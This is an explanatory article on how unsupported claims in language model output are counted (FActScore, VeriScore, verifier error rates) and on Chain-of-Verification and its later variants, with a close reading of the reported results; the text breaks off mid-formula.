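# Chain-of-Verification and detector-guided sampling: reducing unsupported claims in language model output

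## Unsupported claims and how they are counted

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing text, and some of the fluent prose it produces is wrong. An *unsupported claim* is a statement in the output that is false or that the source given to the model does not back. Most researchers call this a "hallucination". Web search and better training reduce such claims but do not eliminate them, so much research goes into checking the text while the model writes it or afterwards. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its own draft, answers them and revises the draft. Other methods use a hallucination detector to score how likely text is to be unsupported, then use the score to select, stop or redo parts of the output.

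Judging these methods requires careful counting, because a check that deletes half of a text may well lower the text's error rate while also removing many true statements.

### How a model writes, and why its answers vary

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

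Suppose the text so far is "The bridge opened in", and the network gives probability 0.55 to "1932", 0.30 to "1931" and the rest to other continuations. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so it writes 1932 every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs on real hardware. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three in ten answers will contain 1931.

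Two settings control the draw. Temperature, $T$, divides the scores $z_i$ before the conversion to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The other setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.8$, only the two years remain in the example, and 1932 comes up about 65% of the time.

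Each token the procedure picks becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with four sampling settings. A Llama model (Meta's family of downloadable models) produced identical text across settings only 34% of the time. But the researchers' labels for its answers agreed 85% of the time, so most of the variation was in the wording.

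An error can be as small as a single token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "born in 2002", where the only wrong token may be the final "02". Such an error doesn't make the sentence any less fluent.

### False about the world, or missing from the document

The Perplexity AI search assistant once wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, but Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. This error, one of those collected in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), is a clear example of a claim that is false about the world.

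If a model summarises a hospital discharge letter and adds that the patient does not smoke, when the letter never mentions smoking, the claim is unsupported even if it is true, because the task was to report what is in the letter. A claim can also be supported but false, as when the summary copies a wrong date of birth from the letter. A verifier that compares the summary with the letter will flag the smoking claim but not the date of birth.

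According to Kim and colleagues, early research on text generation used "hallucination" to mean unfaithfulness to a source. The word spread to factual errors of all kinds once people began asking models questions without giving them a document. Kim and colleagues want to limit it to confident wrong answers, which would exclude "I don't know." When they surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 agreed that the two kinds of response should be kept apart, and four said their own work had done so. Declining to answer, or withholding a claim, is called *abstention* and needs to be counted separately.

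Kim and colleagues also sort wrong answers by asking the model the same question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and decoding settings. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods, they found that attempts at correction worked far better on semantic illusions. This is roughly what one would expect, because a model that questions its own draft without outside help can correct an error only if some way of asking produces the right answer.

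### Splitting an answer into claims

Marking a long answer simply right or wrong throws away most of the information. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's sentences carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. Their remedy, FActScore, breaks the text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three: the birthplace, the year and the prizes. An annotator then looks up each fact in a chosen knowledge source, which for the biographies was English Wikipedia. For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$, the score is

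$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts that it answers. One of their illustrations has an answer at 66.7% beside another at 10%; a rule that demanded every fact be right would give both zero.

On biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The scores of these 2023 systems are of historical interest, but the patterns are more useful. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. In all three systems, facts towards the end of a biography were less reliable than those at the start. Min and colleagues suggest that later facts are less reliable because common facts such as nationality tend to come first and early errors carry over into what follows.

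The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but they would not hold for a legal argument.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic judges, and the results give a first reason for caution about verifiers. When they asked ChatGPT "True or False?" about single facts from its own biographies, without supplying evidence, the estimated score was 90.1%, compared with the 58.3% that human annotators had found. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered the estimate to 65.1%, and most of the remaining mistakes were unsupported facts that ChatGPT marked as supported. A judge that combined a smaller LLaMA model with a second statistical test came closer,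 at 58.7%. ChatGPT was better on individual facts, but the combined judge gave a more accurate total because it erred in both directions and the errors cancelled out. This makes the combined judge good enough for ranking systems but not for deciding which sentences to delete.

Wikipedia covers people better than most other topics, and later checkers turned to web search. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) reuses FActScore's splitting step, rewrites each claim so that it stands on its own, drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for the rest. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE splits sentences into too many claims. From one sentence about a museum, Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place, so the sentence counts four times in the score. SAFE also extracted claims that no search could confirm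 or refute, such as that somebody's grandfather had assembled a TV.

VeriScore uses a language model to read each sentence together with its neighbours and extract only the claims that a reader could verify. It sends each claim to Google as a query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. They were inconclusive for the other 42%, often because they never mentioned some part of the claim. In later experiments, Song and colleagues combined contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class. A claim counted as unsupported in a search-based score is therefore usually one for which the search found no adequate evidence, and some of those claims will be true.

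Checking claims this way is slow. SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps alone took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 when Song and colleagues ran them one after another. Obeso and colleagues built a detector that runs while the model writes because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each requiring several searches.

### Precision and the claims that remain

FActScore measures *factual precision*, the share of stated claims that are supported. The easiest way to raise it is to state less. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score. In their comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37, a difference that precision alone doesn't show.

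The counterpart is *factual recall*, how much of what belongs in the answer is actually there. VeriScore approximates it by volume, with a formula that it takes over from SAFE. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $P$ its precision, and $K$ the number of claims that a full answer should contain (Song and colleagues use the median across all the models' answers). Then

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

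If a draft has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and $K = 20$, then precision, recall and $F_1@K$ are all 0.75. If a cautious revision cuts the draft to four claims, all supported, precision rises to 1.0, but recall drops to 0.2 and $F_1@K$ falls to 0.33.

The number of claims is a crude measure of completeness because it doesn't show which claims remain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by collecting relevant facts from retrieved documents and measuring how many of them the answer covers. Few studies of checking do this, so a reader should at least look for the number of correct claims before and after checking.

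The same trade-off appears in how often current models abstain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without search, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th on the part that penalises wrong answers where the model could have abstained.

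### The verifier's two kinds of error

A *verifier* is whatever judges the claims: the same model, another model or a detector. It can pass a wrong claim, which is a *false acceptance*, or flag a correct one, a *false alarm*. Suppose a verifier examines 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong (the numbers are invented):

| | Verifier passes | Verifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 6 (false acceptances) | 14 | 20 |
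| Correct claims | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* claims that are not flagged, 6/20 or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of *correct* claims that are flagged, 8/80 or 10%. Deleting every flagged claim leaves 78 claims, 72 of them correct, which raises precision from 80% to about 92% but also removes eight correct claims.

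If a verifier flags wrong and correct claims at fixed rates, it flags more correct claims for each wrong one it catches as the language model makes fewer errors. For example, a verifier that flags 70% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones might check 1,000 claims, 40 of them wrong. It would flag 28 wrong claims and 96 correct ones, so more than three quarters of its flags would be on correct claims.

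Many papers report *recall* and *specificity* instead. Detectors usually treat wrong claims as the "positives". Recall is then the share of wrong claims that the verifier catches, and the false acceptance rate is 1 − recall. This recall is unrelated to the factual recall discussed above. Specificity is the share of correct claims that the verifier passes, and the false alarm rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is 1 − specificity. In the table, recall is 70% and specificity is 90%. Some papers treat *correct* answers as the positives, which makes 1 − recall the false alarm rate and 1 − specificity the false acceptance rate. The convention is worth checking before comparing any two numbers.

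Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, a strong model, with web search to label the training text for their detector. To test this labeller, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and planted known errors in them. It caught 729 of the 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, so its false acceptance rate was 19.4%. Its false alarm rate, measured on the unchanged items, was 15.8%.

Most detectors output a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a claim is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances but adds false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random wrong item a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose two wrong claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5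 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector that Obeso and colleagues trained for one Llama model reached 0.90. The number of errors it catches and the number of true claims it flags still depend on the threshold, so an AUROC of 0.90 does not mean that it catches 90% of errors.

### How often leading models still get it wrong

*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, uses an automatic judge that opens the sources a model cites and reads them in full. A claim fails if the reference is invalid or its content does not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking had hallucination rates of about 30% even with web search, and Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 60% without it. Newer models have since replaced both, and the questions are deliberately hard, so 30% is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use.

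In its *GPT-6 Astra* launch post, OpenAI reports much lower rates on an "internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says in the post that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two percentages have almost exactly that ratio, so the benchmark probably measures what the model claims it can do, which is much narrower than factual error in general. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the 4.2% figure changed to 2% on launch day and then changed back, and quoted two Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items.

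OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, though OpenAI warns that the absolute rates on these conversations are far above those in ordinary use. One measure is whether a response contains *any* error, and a rate per response can differ greatly from a rate per claim. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors fall independently, an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one.

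## Chain-of-Verification: the procedure and its first experiments

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to name some politicians born in New York. Its list included Hillary Clinton, born in Chicago, and Michael Bloomberg, born in Boston, and rewording the request produced the same two errors. Short questions about where individual politicians were born got more accurate answers, so the model evidently had some of the information missing from its list. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) prompts the model for that information and then uses it to correct the draft.

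### The four steps

The procedure needs only one language model, which receives a different prompt at each step. With the New York question it goes like this:

1. The model answers the question in the ordinary way. Its list begins with Clinton, Donald Trump and Bloomberg.
2. A second prompt contains the question and the draft, and the model writes questions that would test the draft's claims: "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and the same for the other names.
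3. The model answers these questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. A final prompt contains the draft together with the questions and answers, and the model writes a new list. This one begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The paper's illustration shows only the top of each list, so Ocasio-Cortez may have been further down the draft list or may have been added during the revision. This last step rewrites the answer and can add names as well as remove them.

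The experiments used Llama 65B, a 2023 Meta model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers therefore put worked examples into each prompt (three in the biography prompts), and the model continued the pattern. In the revision prompt for biographies, each example has a passage from the draft, the words "From another source", the verification questions with their answers, and finally a passage that keeps what is consistent between the draft and the answers.

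The "other source" is the same model, so CoVe tests whether two of the model's own statements agree. If the draft is wrong and the separate answer is right, the revision should drop the claim, as with Clinton. If the model makes the same mistake twice, the claim stays, which is a false acceptance. If the draft is right but the separate answer is wrong, the revision may drop a true claim, which is a false alarm. CoVe can only help if the separate answers are more accurate than the draft, or at least wrong in different places.

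### What each prompt contains

There are four variants of the procedure, and they differ mainly in what is in the prompt when the model answers its verification questions.

| Variant | How the model answers the questions | Draft in that prompt? | Other questions in that prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | In the planning prompt, each answer straight after its question | Yes | Yes |
| Two-step | In one new prompt for all the questions | No | Yes |
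| Factored | In a separate prompt for each question | No | No |
| Factor+revise | As in factored, then a further prompt compares each answer with the draft | Only for the comparison | No |

A language model writes text that fits what is already in its prompt. If a draft in the prompt lists Bloomberg among politicians born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where he was born. The two-step variant removes the draft from the prompt used to answer the verification questions. The factored variant also removes the other questions and answers, so one bad answer cannot affect the next, and it can handle more questions than would fit in a single prompt.

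*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had already given some evidence of this tendency to stick to an earlier statement. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations when asked about them in a separate session, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. But Zhang and colleagues tested only wrong explanations, so the figures don't give a false alarm rate, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

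The name "factored" comes from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They had a model split multiple-choice questions into simpler subquestions, and in one test they planted misleading cues in the original prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by 16 points when the model answered the subquestions within that prompt, but by only 3.6 points when it answered each one in a separate prompt. Asking subquestions therefore did not protect the model unless it answered them separately. When there was no misleading cue, accuracy was lower with separate prompts (81.8% against 85.6%).

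Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect the protection to last only as long as the subquestions do not contain the misleading cue. CoVe is vulnerable here because the model writes its verification questions with the draft in its context and can repeat a claim from the draft in a question. Later tests suggest that hiding the draft may not be enough.

Factor+revise has the model compare the draft with the answers before rewriting it, whereas the other variants have it do both in one step. The model labels each fact in the draft "consistent", "partially consistent" or "inconsistent", then builds the final text from the consistent parts.

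The paper illustrates this with a question about the causes of the Mexican–American War. According to the draft, Mexico still considered Texas its territory despite the Texan secession in the revolution of 1835. Asked for the date of secession, the model answers 1836. The dates do not match, and the final answer omits the whole clause, including the true statement that Mexico still claimed Texas. The draft may not have been wrong, since the Texas Revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence in 1836.

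All this takes many prompts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024) published a revised version of the paper at the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and there they give the worst case for factor+revise as

$$1 + s + 2f$$

prompts for a draft with $s$ sentences and $f$ facts. That is one prompt for the draft, one per sentence to plan the questions, and two per fact to answer and compare. A biography with 8 sentences and 17 facts would need up to 43 prompts, though many of them can run in parallel.

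### The experiments

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran CoVe on Llama 65B with greedy decoding and no retrieval, so the model could correct its draft only from memory. They compared the result with the same model's unchecked output.

In two of the four tasks, the model must answer with a list. The 56 Wikidata questions have the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?", and each has about 600 accepted names in the Wikidata database. The 55 Wiki-Category questions are harder, with about eight accepted answers each. They come from *QUEST* (2023), a dataset of queries built from Wikipedia category names, and their topics include Mexican animated horror films and endemic orchids of Vietnam.

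The third task consists of 418 questions from the MultiSpanQA dataset, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. Each question has several short answers. The dataset includes passages containing the answers, but the researchers left these out. In the fourth task, the model writes biographies, and an automatic judge estimates their FActScore.

| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
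|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wiki-Category, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Every variant did better than the draft, and on every task hiding the draft worked better than leaving it in view. The absolute numbers are out of date because Llama 65B is long obsolete. Its drafts also contained many errors for a check to remove, with five out of six names wrong on the Wikidata lists.

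### What the lists lost

Precision on the list tasks is the share of right names among all names listed across the questions, so it equals the average number of right names per question divided by the average total. On Wikidata, the draft lists averaged 0.59 right and 2.95 wrong names per question, a precision of 0.17 (0.59/3.54). After two-step CoVe, the lists averaged 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong names, a precision of 0.36 (0.38/1.06).

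Over 56 questions this comes to roughly 33 right and 165 wrong names before the check, and 21 right and 38 wrong names after it. CoVe thus removed about 127 wrong names (77%) and 12 right ones (36%). Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names "relatively small", which is true of the count, but it is still more than a third of the right names. The average list shrank from three and a half names to about one. With only 21 right names left, at least 35 of the 56 questions had no right name in the final answer. At least 23 had none in the draft.

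If the revision only deleted names, these counts give a false acceptance rate of 23% and a false alarm rate of 36%. If it also added some, the true rates are slightly different.

The ranking of the variants is also based on little data. Two-step and factored CoVe each kept about 21 right names, but two-step let through 38 wrong ones and factored let through about 44. That difference of six names is too small to call two-step better. Joint CoVe let through about 55 wrong names, so the benefit of hiding the draft seems better supported, though the researchers give no confidence intervals for these results.

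On Wiki-Category, the same arithmetic matches the stated precision for the draft (0.55 right and 4.05 wrong names, precision 0.12) and the joint variant (0.30 right and 1.69 wrong, precision 0.15), but not for two-step or factored CoVe. The two-step counts, 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong, would give a precision of 0.49, but the stated figure is 0.21. The factored counts, 0.52 right and 1.52 wrong, would give 0.25 instead of the stated 0.22. The ACL version repeats all of these numbers. Because 0.52 appears in both rows, once for wrong names and once for right ones, it may have been copied incorrectly, but neither version of the paper has enough information to confirm this.

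Precision rose whichever figure is correct, since both 0.21 and 0.49 are well above 0.12. The effect on right names is much less clear. If the stated precision and the count of right names are correct, two-step CoVe lost hardly any right names (from 0.55 to 0.50 per question) and left about 1.9 wrong ones. If the stated precision and the count of wrong names are correct, only about 0.14 right names per question remained, a loss of three quarters. These results are therefore not evidence that CoVe keeps correct answers.

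### Short answers and biographies

On MultiSpanQA, factored CoVe raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers cannot raise recall, so the revision must have added correct ones that the draft lacked. The form of the questions probably explains the difference from the list tasks. If the draft has the wrong year for the printing press, the answer to "When did Gutenberg invent it?" provides the correction, whereas finding out that Bloomberg was born in Boston does not supply another New Yorker. Joint CoVe reached the same precision with a recall of 0.42, so hiding the draft improved only recall here.

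For the biographies, the paper gives the average number of facts beside each score. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how many supported facts were left:

| Text | FActScore | Facts | Supported (approx.) | Unsupported (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint CoVe | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored CoVe | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

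With factor+revise, the number of unsupported facts fell by about half, while the number of supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. This is a far better trade-off than on Wikidata. But these figures are approximate, because FActScore gives every biography equal weight regardless of length. Suppose one biography has 20 facts, half of them supported, and another has five, all supported. Multiplying the average score (75%) by the average length (12.5 facts) gives 9.4 supported facts per biography, but the true average is 7.5. An error of this kind could easily be larger than the estimated loss of half a supported fact.

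The variants in the bottom two rows of the table answer the verification questions in the same way, and differ only in the explicit comparison that factor+revise adds. Factor+revise removed more unsupported facts and kept more supported ones. Llama 65B apparently often had a usable answer but failed to use it well when rewriting. Answering and rewriting can fail separately, and the final score alone does not show which one failed.

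In the ACL version, Dhuliawala and colleagues added biographies drafted by GPT-3 and used InstructGPT as the second model in the CoVe procedure. The score rose from 45.3 to 68.6, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 15.6 to 9.0. Multiplying the score, as a percentage, by the number of facts again gives a rough estimate: supported facts fell from 7.1 to 6.2 per biography, and unsupported ones from 8.5 to 2.8.

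They compared CoVe with SelfCheckGPT, which samples several more answers from the model and removes sentences that those answers don't support. At the threshold they chose, SelfCheckGPT's FActScore was about 61, with six facts left per biography. A stricter threshold raised the score to 76.5, the highest in the comparison and well above CoVe's, but left three facts per biography.

To test whether shorter texts simply score better, the researchers cut the long biographies written by Llama 2 70B Chat, a later Meta model, to ten sentences. The score barely moved, from 41.3 to 42.7, so length alone does not explain higher scores. The uncut Llama 2 biographies had 65 facts, of which about 27 were supported, three times as many as in the CoVe biographies, and about 38 were unsupported. Whether a reader should prefer the uncut Llama 2 biographies or the CoVe ones depends on what the biography is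 for.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that CoVe raised Llama 65B's score to 71.4, above the 61.6 of Perplexity AI, which could search the web. Both scores are estimates from the combined judge of Min and colleagues, which had put Perplexity AI about ten points below its score from human annotators. No annotators rated the CoVe biographies, so the judge's error on them is unknown and the win over Perplexity AI is unproven. Even by the judge's estimates, Perplexity AI scored higher on very rare facts.

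### Open and yes/no questions

The researchers tried three kinds of verification question on the Wiki-Category task. An open question asks for a fact without stating it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" A yes/no question includes the claim. The rule-based questions were yes/no questions that used a fixed template to ask whether a given item answers the original question.

| Verification questions | Joint, precision | Factored, precision |
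|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With separate prompts, open questions did better than yes/no questions, but in the joint variant there was no difference. We would expect this if the problem comes from having the draft's claim in the prompt. A yes/no question repeats that claim, which adds nothing when the prompt already contains the whole draft but reveals part of the draft when it is otherwise hidden. The table supports this explanation only weakly, since it covers 55 questions and the differences are 0.03.

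Some examples from GPT-3.5 make this more plausible. The model correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked when Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, was born, but it answered yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then said in the next sentence that he was born in a hospital in Washington, D.C. These cases are hand-picked, and there is no count of how often such errors occur. The practical advice is to ask for the fact without including the claim in the question, which takes no extra effort.

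### Seventeen per cent and seventy per cent

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that CoVe works because models answer short, specific questions more accurately than questions that call for a long answer. In the Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in Llama's draft lists were right. But when the researchers asked the model a verification question about each name, about 70% of its answers were correct.

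The comparison shows that missing knowledge did not cause all of the errors. A model that answers that Bloomberg was born in Boston had the information needed to leave him off the list. But the two percentages measure different tasks. Listing politicians born in New York requires going from a city and a profession to a person, while answering a verification question only requires naming the city where a given person was born.

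Language models are much better at the second kind of task even when both answers are short. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For the pairs it had got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, and it succeeded only 33% of the time. The older Llama models, whose family includes Llama 65B, showed the same pattern. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the celebrity's name comes first more often in the training text, though they could not inspect it.

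So part of the gap between 17% and 70% probably comes from the direction of the question rather than its length. The paper doesn't test the two separately, which one could do by asking for a single New York politician at a time, or for fifty birthplaces in one long answer.

The 70% figure also doesn't measure how good the model is as a verifier. If the model had answered that Bloomberg was born in Chicago, it would have been wrong, but the answer would still contradict the draft, and his name would rightly be removed from the list. A verifier that rejected every name would have judged 83% of them correctly, because that many were wrong, but it would have left an empty list. Assessing the verifier requires separate accuracy figures for right and wrong names, and the paper gives only the overall figure.

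### Limits of the design

The experiments support answering verification questions without the draft in view. The factored variant, which does this, outperformed the joint variant on all four tasks with the same model and the same plan. The experiments show less clearly how much the verification itself contributes. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not include a control in which Llama 65B simply reread and revised its draft, or one in which it wrote many drafts with the same total compute and kept the best. Some of the gain over the draft may come from having a second attempt with worked examples of a clean final answer.

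In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) require any claim that self-correction beats other methods to rest on comparisons that use similar amounts of computation. They reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves through prompting alone in general tasks. They count CoVe as one of the exceptions and use the New York question to explain why. Its answer is a list of names that can be checked separately, and checking one name is clearly easier than producing the list. They add that many real tasks are not like this. A legal argument or a diagnosis, for instance, is harder to split into facts that a model can check one by one.

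Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that CoVe does not remove all unsupported claims. They tested it only on plainly stated factual errors, not on faulty reasoning or opinions. They also note that the model's own knowledge limits the improvement, and they suggest adding retrieval, as others have since done. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, CoVe may confirm a wrong answer if it has no outside data.

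Much stronger models also improve little with CoVe. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran the four steps on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, again without tools. Of the models' molecular formulas, 21.7% were wrong before CoVe and 18.8% after it. For crystal symmetry groups, the error rate was 5.8% before and 6.0% after. When Polat and colleagues instead checked the formulas against a chemical database and gave the model the correct value wherever the check failed, the error rate for formulas fell to about 4%.

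The obvious verification question for a formula repeats the original question, so CoVe can do little to check the answer. If a model never learned the formula of a recent drug, asking again will not produce it.

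## Later variants: retrieval, training and side effects

CoVe can correct a draft only when the model answers a separate verification question more accurately than it wrote the draft. Stronger models might do this more often. Researchers have also tried giving the model documents to answer from and training it to check itself without special prompts.

### Reruns on newer models

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues tested CoVe and other self-correction methods on models including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Three of their tasks depend mainly on knowledge: HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge; and GPQA, which has hard science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the models. "Chain of thought" asks the model to reason step by step.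 In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, without separate verification questions.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | CoVe | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| GPQA | 18.6 | 16.5 | 37.4 | 40.7 |

Each task had about 100 questions, so CoVe's gain on HotpotQA is about two questions per model. Self-Refine did better on all three tasks, which doesn't support the idea that the gains come from separate verification questions.

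The GPQA gain looks impressive, but I would be wary of it for two reasons that have nothing to do with CoVe.

The paper reports the gain as 18.9 points in its table and 23.2 in its text. The ordinary prompt also scored below the 25% expected from guessing, since GPQA questions normally have four options. Many of the first answers may have been missing or unreadable to the grader, and almost any second pass would repair some of those.

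Polat and colleagues, whose chemistry tests used newer models, found that CoVe brought no real improvement on formation energies either (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). Simply asking the models to criticise and revise their answers raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, correcting 35 wrong answers but making 55 correct ones wrong.

A fair comparison also has to count the extra text these methods generate. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts every token the model generates for a question, including critiques and verification steps that the reader never sees. Its baseline uses the tokens to generate independent answers and takes a majority vote. According to the paper's title, Self-Refine and a related method, Reflexion, perform worse than this baseline with the same number of tokens on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

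The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much compute CoVe uses. A biography may need 43 prompts, but many of the replies are only a few words long. Counting only generated tokens leaves out the prompts the model has to read. For biographies, the baseline would also need a way of combining drafts other than a majority vote, because no two samples are the same.

### Answering the questions from documents

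With retrieval, the system searches a document collection for each verification question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. It then checks the draft against those passages, whereas plain CoVe compares two answers that both come from the model's memory.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 conference paper posted online in September 2026, describes CoVe-RAG+, a system for engineering that combines Chain-of-Verification with retrieval. The system retrieves documents, drafts an answer from them and writes a verification question for each claim. It then answers each question from the documents and gives the answer a confidence score. If the score is too low, it fetches more documents and tries again. If it still cannot verify a claim, it passes the claim to the user with a flag.

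The paper's argument for retrieval is that a model without documents may confirm its own mistake. For example, a model may have learned a minimum wall thickness from a standard that has since changed. It writes the old figure in the draft and gives the same figure when asked separately, so CoVe passes the claim. The argument is sound, but CoVe-RAG+ uses the same documents for the draft and the first check, so an outdated standard in the collection would cause the same error in both.

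The paper reports FActScores of 55.9 for CoVe alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for CoVe-RAG+. The original CoVe paper reports exactly the same scores for Llama 65B's biographies, for the unchecked draft, joint CoVe and factor+revise respectively. Different models answering engineering questions are very unlikely to produce the same three scores by chance, so the scores cannot count as independent evidence. Five engineers also rated the system's factual accuracy at 4.6 out of 5, against 3.8 for CoVe, but these ratings come from the same paper. A more serious case is *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025), which describes its own experimental results as "fabricated".

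The database check of Polat and colleagues is better evidence that outside facts help, and they also work out what its success depends on. Let $e_0$ be the error rate before checking, $r_d$ the share of wrong claims that the check catches, and $r_p$ the share of those that the model then repairs. Let $\phi$ be the false alarm rate and $\rho$ the chance that a false alarm leads the model to replace a correct claim with a wrong one. The error rate afterwards is

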